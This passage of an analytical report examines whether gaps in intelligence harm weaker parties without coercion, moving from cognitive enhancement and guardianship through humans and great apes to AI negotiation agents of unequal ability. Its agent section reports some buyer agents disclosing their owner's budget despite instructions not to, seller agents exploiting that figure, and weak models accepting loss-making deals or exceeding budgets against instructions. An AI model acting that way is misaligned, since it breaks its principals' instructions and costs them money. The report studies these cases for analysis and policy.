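But the roads can change. If racing drivers became the majority and rebuilt every road for traffic at 150 miles an hour, the motorist would fail the test despite driving as well as ever. The racing drivers could then truthfully say that letting the motorist drive would be dangerous.

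Wikler saw that this happens already. In a later chapter on cognitive enhancement, quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Future Incompetence*, he describes people who don't seem slow while they live on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to the city. The majority has arranged city life to suit itself, and it then takes away some of these people's rights in order to protect them. Wikler asks whether people with enhanced intelligence would be within their rights to do the same to everyone else, presumably with kind intentions, and he answers yes.

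He means this partly as a test of consistency. If we find the prospect outrageous, he asks whether we should have been more suspicious of guardians all along, or whether we object only because they would now be taking over *our* lives.

The future Wikler imagines involves two steps, which support different answers to this report's question. First, the abler majority makes life harder for others. If banks adopt contracts that only enhanced people can follow, an ordinary customer can no longer manage money without help, even though nobody has threatened them. This is harm without coercion, as long as we compare the customer's life with their life before the change and the new system doesn't bring benefits that make up for the loss. The second step is to appoint a guardian whose decisions the customer can't refuse. This is coercion, and it requires control of the courts. It is also more serious,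 because a customer who only needs help with contracts can still reject the helper's advice.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* offers a reply based on classical liberalism, the tradition that gives individual freedom priority over the plans of the state. The paper accepts that competent people may restrict the liberties of incompetent people for their own good, but denies that enhanced people may do this to people of normal ability. This principle works well if competence is a fixed level of ability. But if competence depends on the tasks that a society sets, normal people could become incompetent without changing at all, and the principle would then permit enhanced people to restrict their liberties.

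The political philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better doesn't in general entitle anyone to rule, just as it doesn't entitle people to interfere whenever someone else is about to make a mistake. But he makes an exception for what he calls a competence gap, such as the one between adults and children. An enhanced majority would presumably say that this exception applied to people who weren't enhanced.

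A more promising answer is to divide competence into parts. Bromwich and Millum, in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, distinguish the power to change what others may do to us, for example by consenting to an operation, from the right not to have others take over our decisions for our own good. If the two depend on different abilities, an ordinary adult who couldn't understand an enhanced contract might be unable to make a binding one, yet still have the right to decide where to live and whether to have children. The majority could then make its contracts as difficult as it liked without gaining control over anyone's life.

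### Would enhanced people count for more?

Everyone in Wikler's argument could still matter equally, as parents and children do. A more alarming possibility is that enhanced people would have higher moral status, so their interests and rights would count for more than ours. Many people think humans matter more than animals because human minds can do more. If that is the reason, minds more capable than ours might matter more than ours. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan argues that the prospect of enhancement worsens some inconsistencies in ordinary beliefs about moral status, though it may also help explain why people are inviolable.

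The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that the moral status of persons also depends on a threshold. Anyone who can understand reasons and be held to account for acting on them has this status, and being better at this doesn't raise it. People who believe in a higher status would have to say which further ability earns it, and Buchanan doubts they can.

This threshold is much harder to move than the one for competence. A woman who can resent an insult, explain what was wrong with it and apologise for her own insults can do so on a farm or in a city, however complicated tax forms become. But equal status gives people limited protection, since children have it and adults still decide where they live.

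*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* (Douglas 2015) describes a loss that could occur even if status stayed equal. We usually think it permissible to have democratic institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities can't understand, and to keep children from voting. By the same reasoning, people with greatly enhanced abilities might be entitled to set up institutions too sophisticated for the rest of us to take part in effectively. It would then be easier to exclude ordinary people without injustice, and Douglas suggests that this change could itself be a harm. He does not conclude that it obviously outweighs the benefits of enhancement, which for unenhanced people might include cheaper goods and faster scientific progress.

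### Support instead of guardianship

Wikler's argument assumes that when people can't manage a task alone, someone else should decide for them. Lawmakers have gradually moved away from this assumption. Under the older legal tradition, a person was either competent or not, and someone judged incompetent could lose control of all their decisions at once. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* defends limited guardianship laws, which leave people in charge of whatever they can handle. Under such laws, a man might need a guardian to manage an inheritance but not to choose a flatmate.

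The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) goes further by recognising, in Article 12, that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It requires governments to give them access to the support they need to use that capacity. The committee that monitors the convention reads this as a duty to replace guardianship with supported decision-making. For example, if a woman with an intellectual disability has to decide about an operation, someone she trusts can go through the forms with her, explain the risks in plain words and help her tell the surgeon what she wants, but she makes the decision.

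This is a good answer to much of Wikler's problem, because a society that makes life more complicated would owe people more help and gain no right to overrule them. It is less convincing for someone in a coma or with very advanced dementia, who may be unable to express any wish for others to support. Canada and Australia joined the convention with declarations that let them keep substitute decision-making in some cases. Practice has also changed slowly. McDonough and Taylor find that schools still emphasise guardianship when planning for pupils' adult lives.

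Support also does not close the gap in ability. A helper who understands the forms much better than the person signing them can steer the choice by explaining one risk and skipping another, and the person may never notice. Buck had a guardian and later a lawyer, both of whom were supposed to act in her interest. When Strode asked Buck at her hearing before the colony's board whether she had anything to say, she said it was up to "my people".

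## Humans and great apes: a gap in both intelligence and power

The officials who sterilised Carrie Buck may have been no more intelligent than she was, but humans are more intelligent than gorillas, chimpanzees and orangutans, and far more powerful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses gorillas to explain why he worries about machines that could outthink people. In a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), he notes that the gorillas' ancestors accidentally started the line that led to humans about ten million years ago, and writes that the gorillas' species now "has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow."

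Russell expects a gap in intelligence to come with a gap in power. In a World Economic Forum interview, he said that machines more capable than people in every dimension of intellect would be "in a real sense, more powerful than human beings", and that people would then have to find a way to keep power over them forever.

He is clearly right that gorillas depend on human choices. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) reports a sharp difference in recovery between the two subspecies of eastern gorilla. Grauer's gorillas have declined by roughly 60 per cent in 20 years, according to Mongabay's *Ebola, twins and women-led conservation* (2026). Mountain gorillas numbered 1,063 in the counts of 2015 and 2018, and a Ugandan wildlife official quoted in Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026)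 says that early results from a new census show growth. The official gives part of the credit to a scheme that pays nearby villages a share of the money tourists spend to see the gorillas. The scheme gives people a reason to want the gorillas alive, but the gorillas had no part in creating it.

### How apes come to harm

Time reported in 2016 that the number of eastern gorillas had fallen by more than 70 per cent in two decades, largely because of illegal hunting. Much of the hunting took place around remote villages and illegal mining camps, where the authorities had little presence. Traffickers also take young orangutans to sell as pets, and sometimes kill the mother to get the infant.

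The coercion-only view can explain all of this. Capture is plainly coercion. A hunter who shoots a gorilla for meat uses force against a victim that would resist if it could, even though he isn't trying to make it comply with anything.

Orangutans also lose their forests, often to people who want nothing from them. The Tapanuli orangutan of Sumatra, recognised as a separate species in 2017, is the rarest great ape, with an estimated 716 in the wild. Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026) attributes about 70 per cent of the direct forest loss in its range to small farms and logging, although a gold mine and a hydropower plant are encroaching too. A farmer who fells an acre to plant crops makes no threat and may never see an orangutan, but this displacement leaves the animals worse off than if the forest were still standing.

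The Bornean orangutan is far more numerous but has lost far more animals. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *멸종 위기 '오랑우탄'…다음은 우리일 수 있다*, puts the present population at about 104,700 and the loss between 1999 and 2015 at more than 100,000. Logging, fires and palm-oil plantations were the main causes, and poaching added to the losses. Orangutans live mostly in the trees, so a road or a plantation can cut them off from food on the other side. Females give birth only once every seven to nine years, so even modest losses are hard to recover from.

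Some of the harm to the apes is indirect. Hanung's *Forest loss, wildfires put orangutans at high extinction risk* (2026) reports that smoke from forest and peat fires chokes orangutans in Borneo. In November 2025, a cyclone set off landslides in Sumatra that killed an estimated 58 Tapanuli orangutans, about 7 per cent of the species. Terra Daily's *Climate change-fuelled storm decimated world's rarest great ape* describes a study that links the disaster to climate change. If the link is sound, commuters on other continents who have never heard of the animal are among the people partly responsible.

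Officials sometimes give such disasters too much of the blame. An Indonesian government survey found 11,694 Sumatran orangutans as well as the 716 Tapanuli ones, according to Xinhua's *Survey shows Sumatran orangutan population decline amid conservation challenges* (2026). *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says* (Gunawan, 2026) reports that the deputy forestry minister blamed the decline on broken-up forests and on natural disasters, including the floods and landslides of late 2025. But the survey ran from 2021 to 2023, so broken-up forests can explain what it found, while those floods and landslides can't.

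People who wish gorillas well can also endanger them. Gorillas catch human diseases, which the Ugandan official counts among the biggest threats to them, so a tourist who comes to admire a gorilla could fatally infect it by coughing.

### Is felling a forest a kind of force?

A defender of the coercion-only view might say that clearing a forest counts as force. A tree with a nest in it is the nearest thing an orangutan has to a house, and if a developer bulldozed a house with a family living in it, we would call that force even if he had never spoken to them.

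This is persuasive when the animal is sitting in the tree. It is harder to accept when the cause is less direct. For example, an orangutan would go just as hungry if the farmer left every tree standing but picked all the fruit. The comparison with the house also relies on the family's right to live there. A developer who demolishes his own building next door with the same bulldozer may ruin the family's business, but he doesn't coerce them. So to decide whether the farmer used force, we would first have to decide whether the orangutan had a right to the forest, and the coercion-only view would become a claim about rights rather than causes. If taking away someone's living always counted as force, even a grocer who lost his customers to a better shop would be a victim of coercion, and the view would no longer differ from its rival.

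A better defence of the coercion-only view is that it is defined by the ability to coerce. It says a gap does harm only when the more intelligent side *can* coerce the other, and humans can coerce orangutans whether or not a particular farmer does. This ability matters even when unused, because palm-oil companies would have to negotiate with orangutans if the orangutans could burn down plantations in revenge.

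I think this defence succeeds, in the sense that forest clearing doesn't refute the view. But it makes the view much less reassuring.

Even if Indonesia ended all poaching and trafficking, orangutans would still lose habitat to farms. Forbidding threats and violence would therefore protect the weaker side from only some of its losses.

### Did intelligence give humans their power?

Russell's comparison also relies on the idea that humans dominate gorillas because humans are more intelligent, which Grace thinks is mostly wrong. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from across the oceans. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's intelligence, stored up over thousands of years in tools, books and habits. He can also coordinate with others better, since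 he has banks and instant messages while Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without all this gets you "nearly nothing".

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues for a similar view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He gives the example of the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate safely, but they didn't prepare it in the way that removes its poison. Burke and Wills died in a place where Aboriginal people were raising families. They lacked a recipe that no individual was likely to work out in time, though they were no less intelligent than the people who had it.

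Put in steps, the argument from cumulative culture runs like this:

1. People have had roughly modern brains for a few hundred thousand years.
2. For most of that time they lived in small groups and had little power over nature.
3. Their power grew enormously in the last ten thousand years or so, while their brains stayed much the same.
4. So shared knowledge and coordination explain the growth in power, and individual intelligence does not.

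The second premise is a little too strong. Many of the largest animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, long before anyone there farmed, though researchers disagree about how much the climate contributed. But those people already had fire, weapons and generations of hunting knowledge, so the example fits the rest of the argument well enough.

The conclusion explains why Bob has more power than Alice, but not why he has more power than a gorilla. If Alice had grown up in Bob's town, she would have learned to read and would probably have done better than Bob, whereas a gorilla raised there would not have learned to read.

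### Children and apes take the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tried to find out what human children have that apes lack. They gave the same 16 tasks, lasting three to five hours in total, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a hint about where a reward was and copying a solution someone had just demonstrated.

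| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Using a stick as a tool | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and did about twice as well on the social ones. If the difference were one of general intelligence, the children should have done better on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from a group, which appear early and let children learn the rest of what the group knows.

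The paper gives some reasons for caution. The children did better than the apes on several tasks about hidden causes, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward, so the human speciality may be reasoning about things nobody can see, including other people's thoughts. Humans also designed and ran the tests, though earlier studies gave no sign that this held the apes back. Later research has found a somewhat smaller social difference. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that look towards the place where someone wrongly believes an object to be, which suggests they have some grasp of what others believe.

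Copying also accounts for nearly two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks, and each participant had only three trials of it. That is limited evidence for such a large conclusion. But copying is the skill that matters most for cumulative culture, and the children scored far higher on it, at 86 per cent against the chimpanzees' 10.

### Culture as part of intelligence

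Intelligence includes the ability to learn, so if the special human skill is learning from others, it is odd to contrast that skill with intelligence. Someone who watches a neighbour prepare nardoo, sees which steps matter and repeats them has solved a problem intelligently, even though somebody else solved it first. If this reply is right, the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues shows where the intelligence gap between humans and apes lies, but not that the gap is smaller.

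Orangutans offer some support for the idea that evolution improves social learning and individual problem-solving together. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, so they have more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared the two in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and found that the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This is only one pair of species, though, and the cleverer one is now much rarer in the wild.

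The reply is right about the ability to learn from others, but that ability is distinct from what people learn. The roads, vaccines and chainsaws Bob inherited aren't part of his intelligence, and he would lose most of their benefits if he were alone in a forest. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) uses the term "collective intelligence" for what a group achieves beyond the reach of any member, and notes that humans have taken this further than any other species. The logging company that clears a forest is one such group, and it can do so without any especially bright members.

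Intelligence seems to have been necessary for human power over apes but far from sufficient. It let people accumulate knowledge, which gave them power when combined with growing numbers and better organisation. Humans converted intelligence into power in this way over hundreds of thousands of years.

### Elephants, gnats and ravens

Grace points out that, among other animals, more intelligent species don't always gain control over less intelligent ones. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats, but they don't rule gnats, and it isn't obvious that they have more control over their surroundings.

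But elephants don't want anything gnats have, so they have no reason to rule them. Elephants also can't build on each other's discoveries as people do. The example shows that not every gap in intelligence leads to control, but Russell could accept that and say that human intelligence is of a different kind.

Animals that live near humans are a better test, because humans are the more intelligent species in every case. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens did about as well as apes on tests like those of Herrmann and colleagues. Ravens are common across much of the northern hemisphere, while all three species of orangutan are critically endangered. The gaps in intelligence and power between humans and each animal are about the same, since people can shoot ravens as easily as orangutans. Ravens have fared better because they eat almost anything,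 breed every year and don't need a rainforest.

Rats suggest that neither intelligence nor power is always enough to get rid of an unwanted species. Most cities spend money on poison and traps, but the rats remain because they breed faster than people can kill them and live in places that people can't easily reach.

Strength and intelligence do not always protect animals from people. African forest elephants are intelligent and much stronger than people, but the IUCN's *DNA methods help uncover further African Forest Elephants* (2025) estimates that only about 135,690 remain and lists the species as critically endangered. Something with no intelligence can also kill animals in large numbers, as Ebola did when it killed around 5,000 western lowland gorillas in 2002 and 2003.

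*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further and questions whether general intelligence helps a species to last. It suggests that a cheetah able to reason about evolution might decide that speed was the most valuable trait, and that humans may be making the same mistake about intelligence. This is a fair warning to humans, but it doesn't make gorillas any safer, because a species that ruins itself within a few thousand years can ruin many others first.

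### Animals that people want

Apes suffer mostly because they live on land people want or because a few people want their meat or their young, while farmed animals suffer because almost everyone wants something from them. People slaughter roughly one and a half billion pigs a year, most of them confined for their whole lives.

The farmer needs the pigs, so this isn't displacement. The farmer confines them by force and kills them when they reach the right weight. Their usefulness is the reason for the force, and it protects them no better than it would have protected Hume's weak creatures, because a pig can't withhold its meat.

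Population figures are a useful measure of how apes have fared, but they are misleading for pigs, which are among the most numerous large mammals on earth. A farmed pig is much worse off than it would be if the farmer gave it space and let it grow old. This comparison assumes that the pig already exists. It is unclear what to compare its life with if there had been no farm, because that particular pig would never have existed.

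The intelligence gap makes it easier for farmers to coerce pigs. If a pig learns to lift a simple latch, the farmer can fit one that it can't work out. If pigs could plan an escape together or understand that the lorry was taking them to slaughter, farmers would need guards as well as fences. But the gap doesn't explain why farmers confine pigs. Many people think that pigs are at least as clever as dogs, yet the same family may keep a dog as a pet and eat pork.

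### What could separate the two gaps?

Humans today are ahead of apes in both intelligence and power, so we can't tell from the apes' present state which gap harms them. The past comes closer to separating the two gaps. For most of the time that people with modern brains have existed, they had spears and fire but no guns, chainsaws or plantations, and apes lived on across large parts of Africa and Asia. As far as anyone knows, the intelligence gap did apes little harm during that time, which favours the view that unequal intelligence causes harm only when the powerful can coerce the weak.

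But the gap didn't stay harmless, because the descendants of those people used their greater intelligence to acquire the power their ancestors had lacked. No ape could have noticed this, let alone stopped it. A defender of the gap view can say that the danger was there from the start and the harm just took a long time to happen. In another case, the delay would depend on how quickly the more intelligent side could build up knowledge or acquire knowledge that others already had.

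Mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas, the two kinds of eastern gorilla, are presumably about equally intelligent, so humans are equally far ahead of both. Mountain gorillas have done better where people have protected them and shared the income from tourism, while illegal hunting has continued where governments have little control. Restraining human power therefore seems to reduce the harm even when the intelligence gap stays the same. But this restraint depends on other humans, and the gorillas could not make them continue it if tourists stopped coming.

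## AI agents of unequal ability bargaining for people

Intelligence is easier to separate from power when AI agents bargain for people than when humans deal with apes. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can send messages and close deals for someone. A company can give some people a more capable agent than others while leaving everyone with the same money, rules and freedom to refuse a deal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried this with its own staff.

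### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long small-ads market held in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without asking the employees for approval.

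Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Opus or Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four markets was real, meaning that people handed over the goods afterwards. It was an all-Opus market, and its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants didn't know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they had answered a survey about all four.

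Anthropic assigned the models at random, so shrewder employees were no more likely to get the better agents. The same goods were on sale in every market, so Anthropic could compare the price an item sold for with each model.

| Comparison | Result with Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher |
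| Price received as a seller, allowing for the item and the buyer's model | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid as a buyer, allowing for the item and the seller's model | $2.45 lower |

Either side's advantage was roughly a fifth of the median price ($12) or an eighth of the mean ($20.05). In one of the largest differences, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

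The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 difference that Anthropic estimated for the same item, so some of it probably arose because the two kinds of pair traded different items. Anthropic also warns that the deals were not randomly assigned. If Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, the price estimates may be too high.

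Participants couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain aggressively. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less.

### Did anyone notice?

The survey asked people to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and they ranked everything they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred their results with Opus, and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage.

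The rankings are weak evidence for this. Of the 28 people, 17 preferred Opus, which is the direction we would expect if people did notice, but at least 20 would have had to prefer it for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. People were also ranking whole collections of goods, so price was only one consideration. In the real market, for example, an Opus agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. The fairness ratings are more convincing, because participants saw their results from all four markets and still rated the two models' deals alike. But someone who sold a broken bicycle for $38 may well think the deal was fair, even if they could have got $65.

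The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded cheap goods with colleagues, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Anthropic did not try to create a competitive market. Businesses would exploit a bargaining advantage more aggressively, but Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, doubts that better agents would earn sellers much more in ordinary online shops, since prices there are usually fixed.

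Shoppers' agents already differ in more basic ways. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that Visa tested agents on tasks such as buying a television. The agents failed nearly half the time, and some did clearly better than others.

### Simulations with larger sums

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. They told the seller's agent the wholesale cost, but told the buyer's agent only the retail price and its own budget. To estimate how much money a user loses by having a weaker agent, they compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model replaced one copy. Buyers with weaker agents paid 1 to 2 per cent more, while sellers with weaker agents received 9.5 per cent less on average and 14 per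 cent less in the worst case.

These are percentages of the price, so the loss would be larger as a percentage of the seller's profit. A shop that buys something for 80 and sells it for 100 makes 20. If its agent settles for 9.5 per cent less, it makes 10.50, just over half as much.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a business deal in which a manufacturer and a retailer must agree on a quantity and a total payment, or both get nothing. Only the retailer knows whether demand is high or low. One set of experiments paired two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini, and then swapped their roles. As the manufacturer, GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931, while GPT-5-mini made only $680. The two sides' combined profit hardly changed, so the stronger model's extra profit came out of the weaker model's share.

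Liang and Xu also had each model bargain with a copy of itself, so we can see how much difference a stronger opponent made.

| GPT-5-mini's role | Its share of the combined profit against another GPT-5-mini | Its share against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| Seller | 58.1% | 47.7% |

In Project Deal, Anthropic never ran a market in which everyone had Haiku, so Haiku's users may have done badly partly because Haiku negotiates poorly against any opponent. In Liang and Xu's table, only GPT-5-mini's opponent changes, so the loss of 7 to 10 percentage points comes from the gap in ability.

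The Heidelberg game had the opposite result, with low scorers earning more in mixed company, because there both players gained by cooperating.

### Advantages that agents fail to use

Other experiments suggest that a more capable agent, or one in a better position, doesn't always benefit. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house worth $225,000 to the seller and $235,000 to the buyer. They strengthened or weakened one or both sides by changing how good their alternatives were and how urgently they needed a deal. These changes had little effect on the models' bargaining. With details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, even when the seller was in the stronger position. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 even when the buyer was in the stronger position.

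These models were small even by the standards of 2025, and newer ones do respond to their bargaining position. Liang and Xu told both agents how much delay would cost each side. In deals between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers took about 67 per cent of the combined profit when delay cost them less than it cost the sellers, and about 26 per cent when it cost them more. Swapping the two models' roles changed the buyer's share by only 17 points, so a better bargaining position raised an agent's share more than a better model did. This partly supports the view that power matters more than intelligence, although making someone wait for an offer they are free to refuse isn't coercion.

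Understanding the other side doesn't always help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and colour. They scored each side's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal. When they told only the seller's agent what the buyer cared about most, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the buyer's priorities, but they tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for anything in return.

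An agent may find it easier to exploit the other side's limits than its priorities, because a limit shows exactly how far to push. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the risk that an agent knowing the other side's constraints will set its offers to take as much as it can. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar when some sellers' agents asked early on how much the buyer could spend. Some buyers' agents told them, despite instructions not to reveal their budget unless necessary. The sellers' agents then aimed for that figure, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers' agents accepted.

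General ability also doesn't reliably predict bargaining skill when models come from different companies. Qwen3-Max, the most capable of the Alibaba models that Liang and Xu tested, kept only 27 per cent of the combined profit when it sold to the leading OpenAI and Google models. Liang and Xu think differences in training may explain such results, though their experiments can't show which differences matter.

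Training can make an agent easier or harder to take money from. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) gave one agent $100 and told it to keep as much as possible, while another tried to persuade it, without threats or deception, to give to a cause. Across 1,049 games among 15 agents, the identity of the agent holding the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in the amount given, while the identity of the agent asking explained 2 per cent. With the most extreme agents left out, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent.

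The holders that lost least were usually those that refused the first request. When Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to imitate two holders that never lost, its losses fell from 95 per cent of the money to 1 per cent. When another model was trained on conversations in which it was always the persuader, the share it gave away rose from 12 to 84 per cent. Neither kind of training mainly changed the model's intelligence. If this carries over to ordinary bargaining, a less capable agent could be fairly safe from a more capable one simply because it habitually says no.

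### Losing money or gaining less

None of these agents could force or threaten another into a deal, and if an agent refused, its owner kept what they already had, so by the narrow definition nobody was coerced. Yet in Anthropic's market and in Liang and Xu's swap, the side with the better model did better. A defender of the coercion-only view has to say that the other side merely gained less, like the seller who got 48 for a bicycle worth 40.

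This is probably right for most of the deals. Suppose a woman would pay up to $15 for a lamp that an Opus agent could buy for $12. If her Haiku agent pays $2.45 more, she still gains 55 cents, though she could have gained $3. GPT-5-mini's smaller share was also nearly always a gain. Models of its rank in Liang and Xu's main experiments accepted a loss-making contract less than 1 per cent of the time.

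But the weakest models, though free to refuse, sometimes made deals that left their owners worse off than no deal at all. In 36 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, one side or the other made a loss, although Liang and Xu had told the model to reject such contracts. Usually the buyer had overestimated what it would earn from the goods, so it didn't recognise the deal as a bad one. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation, the smallest Qwen model they tested in full exceeded its user's budget in about 12 per cent of cases as a buyer, and sold below cost in about 8 per cent as a seller.

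These losses are clearly harms without coercion, but they don't clearly support the gap view. GPT-4o-mini was bargaining with a copy of itself, so there was no gap in ability. It lost money because it was bad at the sums, and its copy didn't have to be clever to accept the offer. The buyers who gave away their budgets are better evidence, if the sellers who took advantage of them were more capable.

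We need each side's reservation price, the worst price at which it would still prefer a deal to no deal, to tell a loss from a smaller gain. In a simulation, researchers can set these prices in advance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, and had 13 models bargain with a simulated opponent that followed fixed rules. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the available gain they won. In some rounds no price suited both sides, so any agreement meant a loss for at least one of them.

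With real people, researchers have to ask for these limits before the bargaining starts. Anthropic recorded the lowest prices its sellers would accept, so it could check how many items sold for less. Reservation prices would still not show whether people did better with the weaker agent than they would have done bargaining for themselves. If the owner of the folding bicycle would have sold it for $30 in person, Haiku's $38 was a good result. *Project Deal* had no market without agents to compare against.

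Such a market might not be more equal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated directly, so agents may widen some differences between people even when everyone has the same model.

Which comparison matters most depends on what the agents are bargaining over. The lamp's buyer can do without a lamp, so it makes sense to compare her result with no deal. A tenant whose agent negotiates the rent has to live somewhere, and a bad lease can still be better than no home. It seems fairer to compare the tenant's result with what an agent as capable as the other side's would have negotiated, and by that standard the gap in ability does harm.

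### Does it matter if nobody notices?

The woman with the lamp is $2.45 poorer whether or not she ever finds out, and she may even be happier not knowing. If only one lamp were at stake, her failure to notice the loss would hardly make things worse.

A weaker agent's losses matter more when they recur. Overpaying by $2.45 on 200 purchases a year would cost a buyer $490, though someone who noticed after the tenth purchase could switch to another agent. Overpaying by 2 per cent on a $300,000 house costs $6,000, and most people buy too few houses to learn from the experience. If customers can't tell good agents from bad ones, providers also have less reason to improve the bad ones.

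Hume thought his weak creatures had no claim to justice because they couldn't make people feel their resentment. Users who don't know they are losing money won't resent it, so they won't complain to the provider or campaign for better rules, even though they have the legal right to do so. This is the best reason to think an unnoticed disadvantage is worse than an obvious one of the same size. It applies to Anthropic's participants only if they didn't notice their disadvantage, which the survey supports but doesn't establish.

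### Who could even things up?

The most direct remedy is to give everyone an equally good agent. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, hope that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that now comes mainly from lawyers and brokers whom only the wealthy can afford. Giving everyone a free basic agent would be a step towards this, as would matching agents with others of similar ability. A marketplace could do the matching itself, but a free agent would need public money or a legal requirement, since providers charge more for better models.

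Bargaining might still be unequal if everyone had the same model. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that people can also differ in how many agents they have. A dealer with a thousand agents could question every seller in a city before making an offer, even if each seller had the same model. If a marketplace supplied everyone's agent, it would be acting for both sides of every deal. Pattison and colleagues argue that people should normally be able to use their own agents on a website, but the law now gives websites wide freedom to block them.

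Disclosure would be cheaper, but the name of a model means little to most people. Telling them what a better agent would have achieved would help more. A marketplace could rerun a sample of its negotiations with a stronger model, as Anthropic in effect did, and tell users, for example, that they paid about $2 more per item than they would have with that model. A marketplace that earns a commission on the price has little reason to volunteer this, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

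Outright losses are easier to prevent. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models. A separate program would compare each contract with the owner's limit and block any that broke it. An owner or provider can add this check without the other side's cooperation. It would have prevented most of the losses to GPT-4o-mini's clients, but the lamp's buyer would still have paid $14.45 because that price was within the buyer's limit.

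Courts could also hold AI agents to the duties that human agents owe their clients. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) summarises the American rules: an agent must act loyally and within its authority, keep the client's confidences, and be candid and diligent. These rules would count against an agent that revealed its user's budget, but not against Haiku, which may have been loyal and simply worse at haggling.

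Protecting the person with the weaker agent would require the stronger agent to owe that person a duty. According to Loupia's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (2026), Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party. But any money the stronger agent gives up belongs to its own client, who may not have agreed to be generous. A provider that imposed such restraint alone would also risk losing customers to its rivals. The duty would therefore have to come from a legislature, a court or the marketplace, and bind every provider at once.

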